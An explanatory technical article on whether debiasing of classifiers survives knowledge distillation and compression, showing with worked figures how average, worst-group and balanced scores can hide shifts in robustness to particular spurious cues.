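# Debiased student models after compression: stable averages and uneven robustness to particular biases

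## Debiasing, distillation and the tests used to check them

Model compression turns a large trained neural network into one that is smaller or needs less computation, for instance so that it can run on a phone. The best-known technique is knowledge distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to copy the outputs or internal features of a large one (the teacher). Debiasing is separate training that reduces a model's reliance on misleading cues in its data. Compression often comes after debiasing, as Lee and Lee (2023) point out in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, so the model people use may not be the one the developers debiased. The student can keep its accuracy but lose some of the benefit of debiasing, and the loss can be greater for some biases than for others. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, found that overall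 robustness may stay about the same after distillation while robustness to particular biases changes considerably.

### Spurious correlations, groups and scores

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but does not define the task. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds can score well by using the background if nearly all the waterbirds in its training data appear in front of water. It will then misclassify a duck on grass.

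A text example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match gets the first pair right and the second wrong. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 examples in MNLI, a standard training set for the task, where judging by shared words gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one, so training on MNLI does little to discourage the shortcut.

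"Bias" in this literature means reliance on a cue of this kind, which only partly overlaps with the everyday sense of the word. The cue is gender in one of the standard image datasets and mentions of race or religion in one of the text datasets, but a forest background and the word "never" also count as biases, though neither relates to a social group. A bias type is one particular cue, such as word overlap or image background.

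To measure reliance on a cue, researchers sort the data into groups. A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the cue, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The scores then follow:

- In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data drawn like the training data.
- Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. For text this usually means a purpose-built test set. For images, Cheng and colleagues and many others use the accuracy on the worst group instead.
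- Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all groups.
- The spurious gap is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution or worst-group accuracy.
- A per-bias result is a score for one bias type or one group, reported separately.

The spurious gap can be large. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Average test accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on blond men, who are rare in the data, was 41.1%, a gap of 53.7 points.

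### How debiasing works

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right label. Because the cue predicts the right label in most examples, learning it lowers the average loss quickly.

The cue can rarely be deleted from text input. Christopher Clark and colleagues note in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) that the biases they study involve features essential to the task, which a model can't simply ignore. For example, judging entailment requires looking at which words two sentences share. Debiasing methods therefore change the training instead of the input.

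In **product of experts**, a second, deliberately biased model captures the cue, so the main model gains little by learning it. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh et al., 2020) trains its version as follows.

1. Train a weak model in the ordinary way. Cheng and colleagues, who test this method, use a two-layer version of the language model BERT. Its limited capacity makes it likely to pick up easy cues.
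2. Freeze the weak model, so that its weights no longer change.
3. For each training example, add the two models' logits, the raw scores that a network gives each label before converting them to probabilities. If the weak model gives label j the score w_j and the main model gives it m_j, the combined score is e_j = w_j + m_j.
4. Compute the loss from the combined prediction, but update only the main model.
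5. When training ends, throw the weak model away and use the main model by itself.

Adding logits amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them, hence the name. Suppose there are two labels, and the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 because the words match. If the main model is undecided at 0.5, the combined probability is 0.9. The error is then 0.1 if "entailment" is right and 0.9 if it is wrong, so the update to the main model's scores is nine times as large when it is wrong. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the cue is misleading.

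Rabeeh Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), train the biased and main models together and stop the biased model's own loss from changing any parts the two share. Their biased model receives only the part of the input where they expect the cue, such as the hypothesis without its premise. Sanh's group does not assume what the bias is and relies on the weak model to learn it. Both methods protect the main model only against cues that the biased model learned, which is one reason to expect results to differ between bias types.

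**Group distributionally robust optimisation.** This method, group DRO for short, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Writing θ for the model's weights and g for a group, Sagawa and colleagues solve

min over θ of [ max over g of (average loss on group g) ].

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group alongside the model's own weights. At every step it draws an example, increases its group's weight by a factor that grows with the example's loss, and rescales all the group weights to sum to one. It then updates the model in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups with persistently high loss come to dominate training. The method needs a group label for every training example, which can be expensive.

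Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly. On the hair-colour task, group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group when trained to convergence. Both networks had classified nearly every training image correctly, including those of blond men, so group DRO had no poorly classified training group left to improve. With a much heavier penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ERM. Average accuracy was 93.5% and 95.8%, respectively.

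**Upweighting the first model's mistakes.** In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train without group labels in the training set. They train an ERM model for a limited number of steps, then train a second model on the same data with each example the first model misclassified repeated λ times. The best λ was 100 for Waterbirds, the bird dataset described below, and 6 for MNLI. Choosing λ and the length of the first stage still requires a small validation set with group labels.

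The method relies on an early, biased model failing mainly where the cue misleads. Averaged over four datasets, worst-group accuracy rose by 16.2 points over ERM and average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. However, the error set does not always consist of examples where the cue misleads. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, those that mention a demographic identity are more likely to be toxic, so the misleading cases are harmless comments that mention one. Liu and colleagues found that toxic comments with such mentions were over-represented in the error set by a factor of about 8.5, while the harmless ones hardly appeared in it. On that dataset, the method seems to rebalance the two labels more than it picks out examples that contradict the cue.

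**Retraining the last layer.** A classifier's last layer is a linear function that weights features, the quantities that earlier layers compute from the input. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suspected that ERM networks learn the right features but weight them badly. They trained one on bird images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but about 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, which showed that the network could recognise the birds.

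Their remedy replaces the last layer of a trained ERM model. From held-out data, they take every example of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. They fit a new last layer on the features of this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They repeat this ten times with different random subsets and average the results. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

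Retraining only the last layer can work only if the necessary features are still present there. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes before that layer. They select features from all layers instead, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Distillation, pruning and quantisation

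Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out the standard form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A teacher's probabilities carry more information than the bare label. If a teacher gives two classes a high probability, for example, the image probably lies near the boundary between them, as Jang Hyun Cho and Bharath Hariharan explain in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019). Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one label, however, which hides this information. Distillation therefore softens the probabilities with a temperature τ. If s_k is the logit for label k, the softened probability is

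p_k(τ) = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ),

where the sum runs over all labels j. At τ = 1 this is the ordinary conversion from logits to probabilities. Suppose a teacher's logits for a sentence pair are 4 for entailment, 2 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. At τ = 1 the probabilities come to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At τ = 4 they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the teacher's preference between the two rejected labels now has a real effect on the student's training.

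The student minimises a mix of two terms. In Lee and Lee's notation, with the terms written out,

L = (1 − α) · CE(y, p^S) + α · KL(p^T(τ) ‖ p^S(τ)).

The superscripts S and T stand for student and teacher, and y is the true label. CE is the cross-entropy, −log p^S_y, which is small when the student gives the true label a high probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k p^T_k(τ) · log[ p^T_k(τ) / p^S_k(τ) ], which is zero when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. α sets the balance between the two terms, from 0, where the student trains on the labels alone, to 1, where it trains only to match the teacher. Lee and Lee test α = 0.5 and α = 1, with τ = 4.

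Hinton's group wrote the second term as a cross-entropy with the teacher's soft probabilities. This differs from the KL divergence by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so training is the same. They also advise multiplying the term by τ², because its gradients scale as 1/τ² and the balance between the two terms would otherwise change with the temperature.

The loss has no term for groups or cues, so the student can learn about them only from the labels and the teacher's outputs on the training examples.

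Some methods train the student to match the teacher's internal features, either alongside its outputs or instead of them, typically by minimising the squared difference between the two models' features. Methods also differ in when distillation happens. DistilBERT, a common small student, was distilled from BERT on general text before any task-specific training, whereas Cheng and colleagues distil teachers that have already been trained on the task and debiased. They call the share of a debiased teacher's performance that remains in its student "distillability". Judging it properly requires a third model, a student trained without the teacher.

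Pruning removes parts of a network. Magnitude pruning removes the individual weights closest to zero first, as described in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021). Structured pruning removes whole units, such as attention heads, which a language model uses to relate words to each other.

Quantisation keeps a model's structure but stores its numbers less precisely. For example, Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) convert BERT's linear layers from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* Developers can quantise a model after training, or account for the rounding during training so that the weights adjust to it.

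### The datasets and their cues

Most of the evidence on whether debiasing survives compression comes from six datasets. The counts below come from Sagawa and colleagues, McCoy and colleagues, Du and colleagues, Lee and Lee, and Gee and colleagues.

| Dataset | Cue | Examples that test it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Words shared by the two sentences | HANS | 30,000 test pairs |
| MNLI | Negation words in the hypothesis | Entailments with negation | 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs |
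| QQP | Words shared by the two questions | PAWS-qqp and PAWS-wiki | 677 and 8,000 test pairs |
| FEVER | Wording of the claim | Symmetric sets v1 and v2 | 712 test pairs each |
| Waterbirds | Background | Waterbirds on land; landbirds on water | 56 and 184 of 4,795 training images |
| CelebA | Gender | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 training images |
| CivilComments | Mention of a demographic identity | Non-toxic comments with a mention | 90,337 of 269,038 training comments |

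MNLI, which some papers call MultiNLI, labels each sentence pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test models trained on it. It covers three heuristics, all of which rest on shared words:

- Lexical overlap: assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
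- Subsequence: assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would then entail "The artist slept".

Each heuristic has 10,000 sentence pairs, generated from ten templates. The heuristic predicts the correct label for half of them and the wrong label for the other half. The hypothesis in a lexical-overlap pair is never also a subsequence or constituent of the premise, so the three scores measure different things even though the heuristics are nested. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a prediction of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. A model that relies only on the heuristics always predicts "entailment" and scores exactly 50%. Du and colleagues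 measured 59.8% for uncompressed BERT, less than ten points higher.

The other MNLI cue is negation. Contradictions in the training data often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis, so a model can learn to predict "contradiction" from those words. Crossing the three labels with the presence or absence of negation gives six groups. A worst-group score on MNLI and a HANS score therefore measure robustness to different types of bias, even when they come from the same model.

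The QQP task is to decide whether two questions from Quora are paraphrases. Models can again rely on word overlap, so the PAWS pairs use scrambled words to create questions or sentences that look alike but can differ in meaning. Cheng and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall, for this dataset, while Du and colleagues report accuracy, so their figures aren't directly comparable. FEVER involves checking a claim against a piece of evidence. Some phrasings in the claims occur with one verdict so often that a model can do well without reading the evidence. The symmetric sets pair the same claim with evidence for and against it, so a model can't predict the verdict from the claim alone.

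For text, Cheng and colleagues also test what they call transfer, using SNLI for models trained on MNLI, and MRPC for models trained on QQP. SNLI and MRPC cover the same two tasks as the training datasets, but neither targets a single cue as HANS and PAWS do.

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. In the test set, each kind is split evenly between land and water, so "average accuracy" is ambiguous. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their share of the training data to get an in-distribution average. Lee and Lee apparently don't use this weighting. They report an average of 75.0% for a student trained with ERM, but weighting their group accuracies by the training counts gives about 95%. Their average is already partly a robustness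 score, so a spurious gap computed from it would be far too small.

The group names also need checking. Sagawa and colleagues identify the smallest group, with 56 images, as waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues, and Lee and Lee, list the same counts but swap the two kinds of bird, so the 56 images appear as landbirds on water. The swap doesn't affect the worst-group score, but it could mislead readers about which birds a student fails on.

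CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Its training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men.

CivilComments is a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The standard protocol records mentions of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White) and crosses each with the two labels. This gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Gee and colleagues record only whether a comment mentions any of the eight, which leaves four groups, and Lee and Lee define the cue the same way. With four groups, a model that does badly on toxic comments that mention Christians but well on the rest can still get a respectable worst-group score.

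## How a stable average can hide a change in robustness

Average accuracy, the spurious gap and worst-group accuracy each reduce several group accuracies to one number, and many sets of group accuracies give the same number. A student can therefore match its teacher's score but fail on different inputs.

### How far a small group can move an average

Let π_g be group g's share of the test examples and A_g the model's accuracy on that group. If every example belongs to exactly one group, average accuracy is

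A_avg = Σ_g π_g · A_g.

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, write the same sum with error rates instead of accuracies, and note that it may mask errors in groups whose share is close to zero. To see how much it can mask, subtract the teacher's average from the student's on the same test set:

ΔA_avg = Σ_g π_g · ΔA_g.

If only one group's accuracy changes, the average changes by π_g · ΔA_g, the group's share of the examples times its change in accuracy. A group with 1% of the examples can therefore lower the average by at most one point, even if the student gets every one of them wrong.

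In CelebA's training set, 44.0% of the images show non-blond women, 41.1% non-blond men, 14.1% blond women and 0.85% blond men. Suppose a student's accuracy is 30 points lower than its teacher's on blond men and the same on everyone else. On test data with this mix, its average accuracy would be about 0.26 points lower (0.0085 × 30). A gain of 0.58 points on non-blond women would cancel that loss, since each change amounts to about 416 of 162,770 images.

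The real test set has almost the same mix. According to the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), 180 of its 19,962 images show blond men, so a 30-point fall in accuracy on them would add 54 mistakes and lower the average by 0.27 points. Falls of this size happen. Lee and Lee distilled a debiased teacher with 78.8% worst-group accuracy on MNLI into a student with 46.2%.

A group's effect on average accuracy depends heavily on its weight. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set but 11.1% of the test set (642 of 5,794 images). A 30-point drop on that group lowers the plain test average by 3.3 points, which most readers would notice. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training shares instead, and with that weighting the same drop lowers the average by 0.35 points.

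Their results include a real example of this, though without compression. With standard regularisation, ERM and group DRO scored 97.3% and 97.4% on average on Waterbirds, but 60.0% and 76.9% on the worst group. Anyone who compared only the averages would conclude that group DRO, the debiasing method, had no effect.

The spurious gap, which is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, does reflect this kind of change. If blond men are the worst group and their accuracy falls by 30 points while accuracy on the other groups stays the same, the gap grows by 29.7 points.

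### Gains that cancel losses

An average can also hide changes in large groups, as long as they go in opposite directions. In this invented example, a teacher and its student take three equally weighted tests, one for each bias type:

| Bias type (invented figures) | Teacher | Student | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Negation words | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Wording of the hypothesis | 60 | 42 | −18 |
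| Average | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The student does better when word overlap is misleading but much worse when the wording of the hypothesis is misleading. Gains and losses like these can offset each other in an average, so overall robustness can stay about level while robustness to particular biases shifts, as Cheng and colleagues found.

Distillation can raise average accuracy while lowering it on some classes. Lukasik's group trained ResNet-34 students on ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, once from the labels alone and once with a ResNet-34 teacher. The teacher raised the student's average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. Accuracy was still lower when they averaged over the 40 worst classes. They grouped images by class rather than by combinations of label and cue, so the result concerns hard classes more than shortcuts.

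Distilling random forests (collections of decision trees) on the income-prediction dataset UCI Adult raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. On CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, however, distillation raised both the average score and the score on the worst class.

Changes in individual answers can also cancel out. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compares ten language models' answers to the same questions before and after each model was quantised in five ways. The paper mostly uses "bias" to mean stereotyping or unequal treatment of social groups, so its results are relevant to how averages can hide changes, but not directly to spurious cues.

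In one study, many answers switched from biased to unbiased or the reverse, even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. The highest switch rate was 21%, on a test of multi-turn conversations in which another model judges the replies. On two tests with fixed answer options, which need no judge, the rate was 13–14%. A per-bias result is also an average over examples, so it can stay level even when many of the individual answers switch.

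### When the gap or the worst-group score stays the same

The spurious gap is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy, so it stays the same when both change by the same amount. For example, a hypothetical teacher might score 84% in-distribution and 70% out-of-distribution, while its student scores 80% and 66%. Both have a gap of 14 points, but the student makes four more mistakes per hundred examples on each test. If robustness is judged by how often a model fails when the cue misleads, the student is less robust.

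The gap can also shrink with no gain in robustness. If the student scored 80% on ordinary examples and 70% on those where the cue misleads, its gap would fall to 10 points only because it had got worse at ordinary examples. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in debiased models. Those trained without a teacher had lower in-distribution accuracy than distilled ones but almost the same out-of-distribution accuracy. Their spurious gaps were therefore smaller, and Cheng's group describes them as less biased. That is true of the gap, but these models were hardly any better at examples where the cue misleads.

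Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem, but it doesn't identify the group. Here is an invented case with the Waterbirds groups:

| Group (invented figures) | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95 | 95 |
| Landbirds on water | 75 | 60 |
| Waterbirds on land | 60 | 75 |
| Waterbirds on water | 92 | 92 |
| Worst group | 60 | 60 |

The teacher is worst at waterbirds on land, and the student is worst at landbirds on water. A student that answered "waterbird" slightly more often could produce roughly this pattern with no real change in how much it relies on the background. The plain mean of the four groups is 80.5 for both models, so it doesn't show the swap either. The average weighted by each group's share of the training data falls by 0.4 points, because landbirds on water are more common there than waterbirds on land, but few people would consider such a small drop important.

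A single group's accuracy can also hide changes within that group. Suppose the waterbirds on land are half gulls and half mallards, and a teacher gets 80% of the gulls and 40% of the mallards right, while its student gets 50% of the gulls and 70% of the mallards right. Both models have a group accuracy of 60%. The mix of species matters in practice. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that a moderate change in the species making up the Waterbirds minority group notably lowered worst-group accuracy for most of the existing methods tested.

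Average accuracy on an out-of-distribution test set can also hide failures on some of its examples. Across many models, higher in-distribution accuracy usually goes with higher out-of-distribution accuracy, which some researchers take as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. To look for hidden failures, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of the test set on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

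For chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over the full out-of-distribution set of 71,433 images. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the set, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better in-distribution tended to do worse on that subset. The correlation also reversed on a subset of 25,000 of the 52,823 comments in CivilComments.

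A search for a reversed subset might always find one. Salaudeen and colleagues used separate models to choose the subset and to test it, which rules out a pattern peculiar to the models in the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified examples showed only a weak one, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. In PACS, a dataset of objects in different artistic styles, the reversed subset was only about 6% of the examples. The result seems to be solid evidence that pooled scores can mislead, but weaker evidence of how often they do. In the abstract of the conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of pooling, where an earlier version had "is often".

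### Averages over methods, datasets and training runs

Researchers often average again, over debiasing methods, datasets or random seeds, and opposite changes can cancel out in each of these averages in the same way. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

Suppose two debiasing methods each yield a teacher and a student, and the HANS score falls by 9 points from teacher to student under one method and rises by 9 under the other. The average change is zero, which is of no use to a developer who uses only the first method. Or suppose that one method, run with three seeds, gives changes of −12, +2 and +10 points. The mean is again zero, although one of the three students is clearly worse than its teacher. (Both examples are invented.)

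Cheng and colleagues ran every experiment with three seeds, and their main charts show average differences between models. They report that Sanh's product of experts and KernelWhitening, which works on sentence representations, were particularly sensitive to the seed and to model size. They also found that students trained with and without a teacher had similar average agreement in their predictions, but agreement on out-of-distribution data varied a lot with the dataset, method and type of network, so in those cases the average describes hardly any individual student.

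Averaged over all the quantised models that Hua's group tested, biased answers about people described as short became 1.1% less common and those about men 1.6% more common. For the quantised versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, the changes were −10.3% and +7%. The most extreme single results were −14.1% for short people and +18.6% for men. In their introduction, they describe changes of this size as occurring within the same model, but their detailed results show that the two extremes come from different models, one with 14 billion parameters and the other with 0.5 billion.

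Averaging over datasets also makes results look more repeatable. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies the use of probes (small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations) to estimate the model's uncertainty. When the test task differed from the training task, one probe's score had a standard deviation across five seeds of 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 when averaged over three datasets. The paper treats the lower figure as support for reporting results from one seed. But averaging three equally noisy, unrelated scores would by itself cut the standard deviation from 0.10 to about 0.06. A result for a particular bias is a score on one dataset, so it is still as variable as it was before averaging.

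### One hundred models with the same MNLI score

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known demonstration of how much an average can hide, though it involves neither compression nor debiasing. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, starting from the same pretrained model each time. The runs differed only in the random initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

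On MNLI's development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on 526, which together make up 72% of the set.

On HANS the models differed widely. The variation was largest where the two sentences share words but the first does not entail the second:

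| Non-entailment examples in HANS | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Lexical overlap: prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Lexical overlap: relative clauses | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Lexical overlap: conjunctions | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Lexical overlap: passives | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
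| All lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| All subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| All constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

The first row covers pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The exact accuracies ranged from 0.0%, for a model that treats every such pair as an entailment, to 66.2%. MNLI scores would not distinguish the model at the bottom of this range from the one at the top.

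An overall HANS score would also hide most of this variation. Subject–object swaps are one of 30 equally large subcases, so going from 0% to 66% on them raises the HANS total by only 2.2 points. A change in a rare group can affect the MNLI average even less. Entailments with a negation word make up 0.74% of Sagawa's training set, so a model whose accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0% would lose about 0.7 points on data with the same mix. That is less than the 1.2 points by which the 100 runs differed without any deliberate change.

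The table also helps in judging a compressed model. If an ordinary BERT student scored 40% on subject–object swaps and its teacher 20%, chance differences between training runs could easily explain the gap. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for a score of 20% on passives, since none of the 100 models scored above 4%. The size of a meaningful change therefore depends on the bias type. However, these ranges come from models without debiasing, and debiased or distilled models may vary more or less.

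McCoy's group suggests that training can lead to many different solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. They expect the variation would be even larger if pretraining were also repeated.

Later work has looked at whether differences of this kind are real or noise from a limited test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained image classifiers many thousands of times and estimated how much their accuracy would vary between runs if test images were unlimited. On data like the training data, it varied very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Nearly all the visible differences between fully trained CIFAR-10 models came from the particular images in the test set. On ImageNet-Sketch, one of three shifted test sets, the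 standard deviation was 0.26 points, about eight times the ImageNet figure.

Test-set noise can't explain the HANS results, however. Each subcase has 1,000 pairs, and if a model's errors on them were independent, the noise would have a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. The observed standard deviation for subject–object swaps is 17 points. Jordan also found a large difference between two sizes of BERT on the paraphrase dataset MRPC. Across 1,000 runs of each model, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. The larger model is the more likely teacher, so a single run of the teacher may be a poor guide to what its training method usually produces.

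Variation between seeds can be much larger for another kind of robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often a proof can guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter the prediction. Across ten seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8 points and a range of 83 points. The result is only weak evidence about spurious cues, but it is another example of similar training runs differing far more in robustness than their ordinary accuracy would suggest.

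### Comparing the summary scores

Lukasik's group sets out several alternatives to the average, restated here as accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, (1/G) · Σ_g A_g for G groups. Worst-k accuracy is the mean of the k lowest group accuracies. It equals worst-group accuracy when k is 1 and balanced accuracy when k is G.

The table below applies them to an invented teacher and student on CelebA. The teacher scores 94% on non-blond women, 96% on non-blond men, 92% on blond women and 85% on blond men. The student scores 95%, 97%, 91% and 55% on the same groups.

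| Score (invented figures) | Teacher | Student | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with training shares | 94.5 | 94.9 | Large changes in small groups |
| Balanced | 91.8 | 84.5 | Gains and losses of equal size |
| Worst-2 | 88.5 | 73.0 | Trade-offs between the two lowest groups; changes in the others |
| Worst group | 85.0 | 55.0 | Which group is lowest; changes in all the others |

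The average rises even though the student misclassifies almost half of the blond men. The problem is visible in the other three scores, but each of them can hide a different kind of problem. Balanced accuracy stays the same if one group loses 30 points and three others gain 10 each. Worst-2 accuracy is 70% whether the two lowest groups score 60% and 80% or 50% and 90%. Worst-group accuracy stays the same if the lowest group remains at 60% while two others drop from 90% to 70%.

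Scores that give small groups more weight also depend more on single examples. If a model misclassifies one more blond man in the CelebA test set, average accuracy falls by 0.005 points, balanced accuracy by 0.14 and accuracy on blond men by 0.56. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each minority group had only two examples. One mistake there lowers the group's accuracy by 50 points and, in a dataset with four groups, balanced accuracy by 12.5. A model could get both examples right by luck, and balanced accuracy on the validation data consistently overstated performance on the test data. On the harder datasets, it sometimes also pointed to the wrong training settings.

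## Comparing the teacher, the distilled student and a student trained alone

When a distilled student is less robust than its debiased teacher, the cause may be distillation or the student's smaller size. To separate the two, Cheng and colleagues train three models with each debiasing method: a large teacher, a smaller student distilled from it, and a student of the same small size debiased without a teacher.

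Comparing the teacher with the distilled student measures distillability, the performance that remains after distillation. Comparing the two students measures what distillation contributed. If A_T, A_D and A_S are the scores of the teacher, the distilled student and the student trained alone, then

A_T − A_D = (A_T − A_S) − (A_D − A_S).

The total loss is the loss from using a smaller model minus the contribution of distillation. The student trained alone needs the same debiasing method as the other two models. If it had only ordinary training, A_D − A_S would include the effect of debiasing as well as that of distillation.

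### What two models alone would get wrong

Two experiments on models without debiasing show how far a comparison of only two models can mislead.

Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, trained models to identify the web service behind encrypted network traffic. Abbasi added an input feature that gave a correct clue to the service with probability ρ during training and was random otherwise, and measured reliance on it as the drop in class-averaged F1 when the feature switched from the right value to a wrong one.

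Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, trained BERT and the smaller DistilBERT to detect toxic posts in the HateXplain dataset. They measured how much the true-positive and false-positive rates differ between demographic groups, and took the larger of the two differences. Although this is a measure of fairness, the equation above still applies, and the last two columns below use it to split the total change.

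| Measure (lower is better) | Teacher | Student alone | Distilled student | Change from size | Change from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on planted feature, ρ = 0.9 | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 | +0.082 | +0.011 |
| Reliance on planted feature, ρ = 1 | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 | +0.145 | −0.075 |
| Gender gap, temperature 1 | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | +3.16 | −0.44 |
| Gender gap, temperature 9 | 1.63 | 4.79 | 1.28 | +3.16 | −3.51 |
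| Race gap, temperature 9 | 1.13 | 6.41 | 2.99 | +5.28 | −3.42 |

In the top row, the distilled student relies on the shortcut nearly twice as much as the teacher. Most of this increase is due to the student's smaller size, since the student trained alone relies on the shortcut almost as much. At temperature 1, distillation slightly reduced the gender gap compared with training the student alone, even though the distilled student's gap is 2.72 points larger than the teacher's.

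Comparing only the two students can make distillation look more successful than it is. At temperature 9, the distilled student's race gap is less than half that of the student trained alone, but still over two and a half times the teacher's. Its gender gap is smaller than the teacher's.

The choice of comparison can reverse a trend. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and counted how many of the 1,000 classes had a significantly different accuracy, relative to each model's overall accuracy. As the temperature rose from 2 to 10, the number of classes on which the distilled student differed from the student trained alone rose from 77 to 408, while the number on which it differed from the teacher fell from 314 to 86. Both trends are consistent with the student becoming more like its teacher. The lowest counts mean little, however, because each class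 was tested at the 5% level and about 50 would appear significant by chance.

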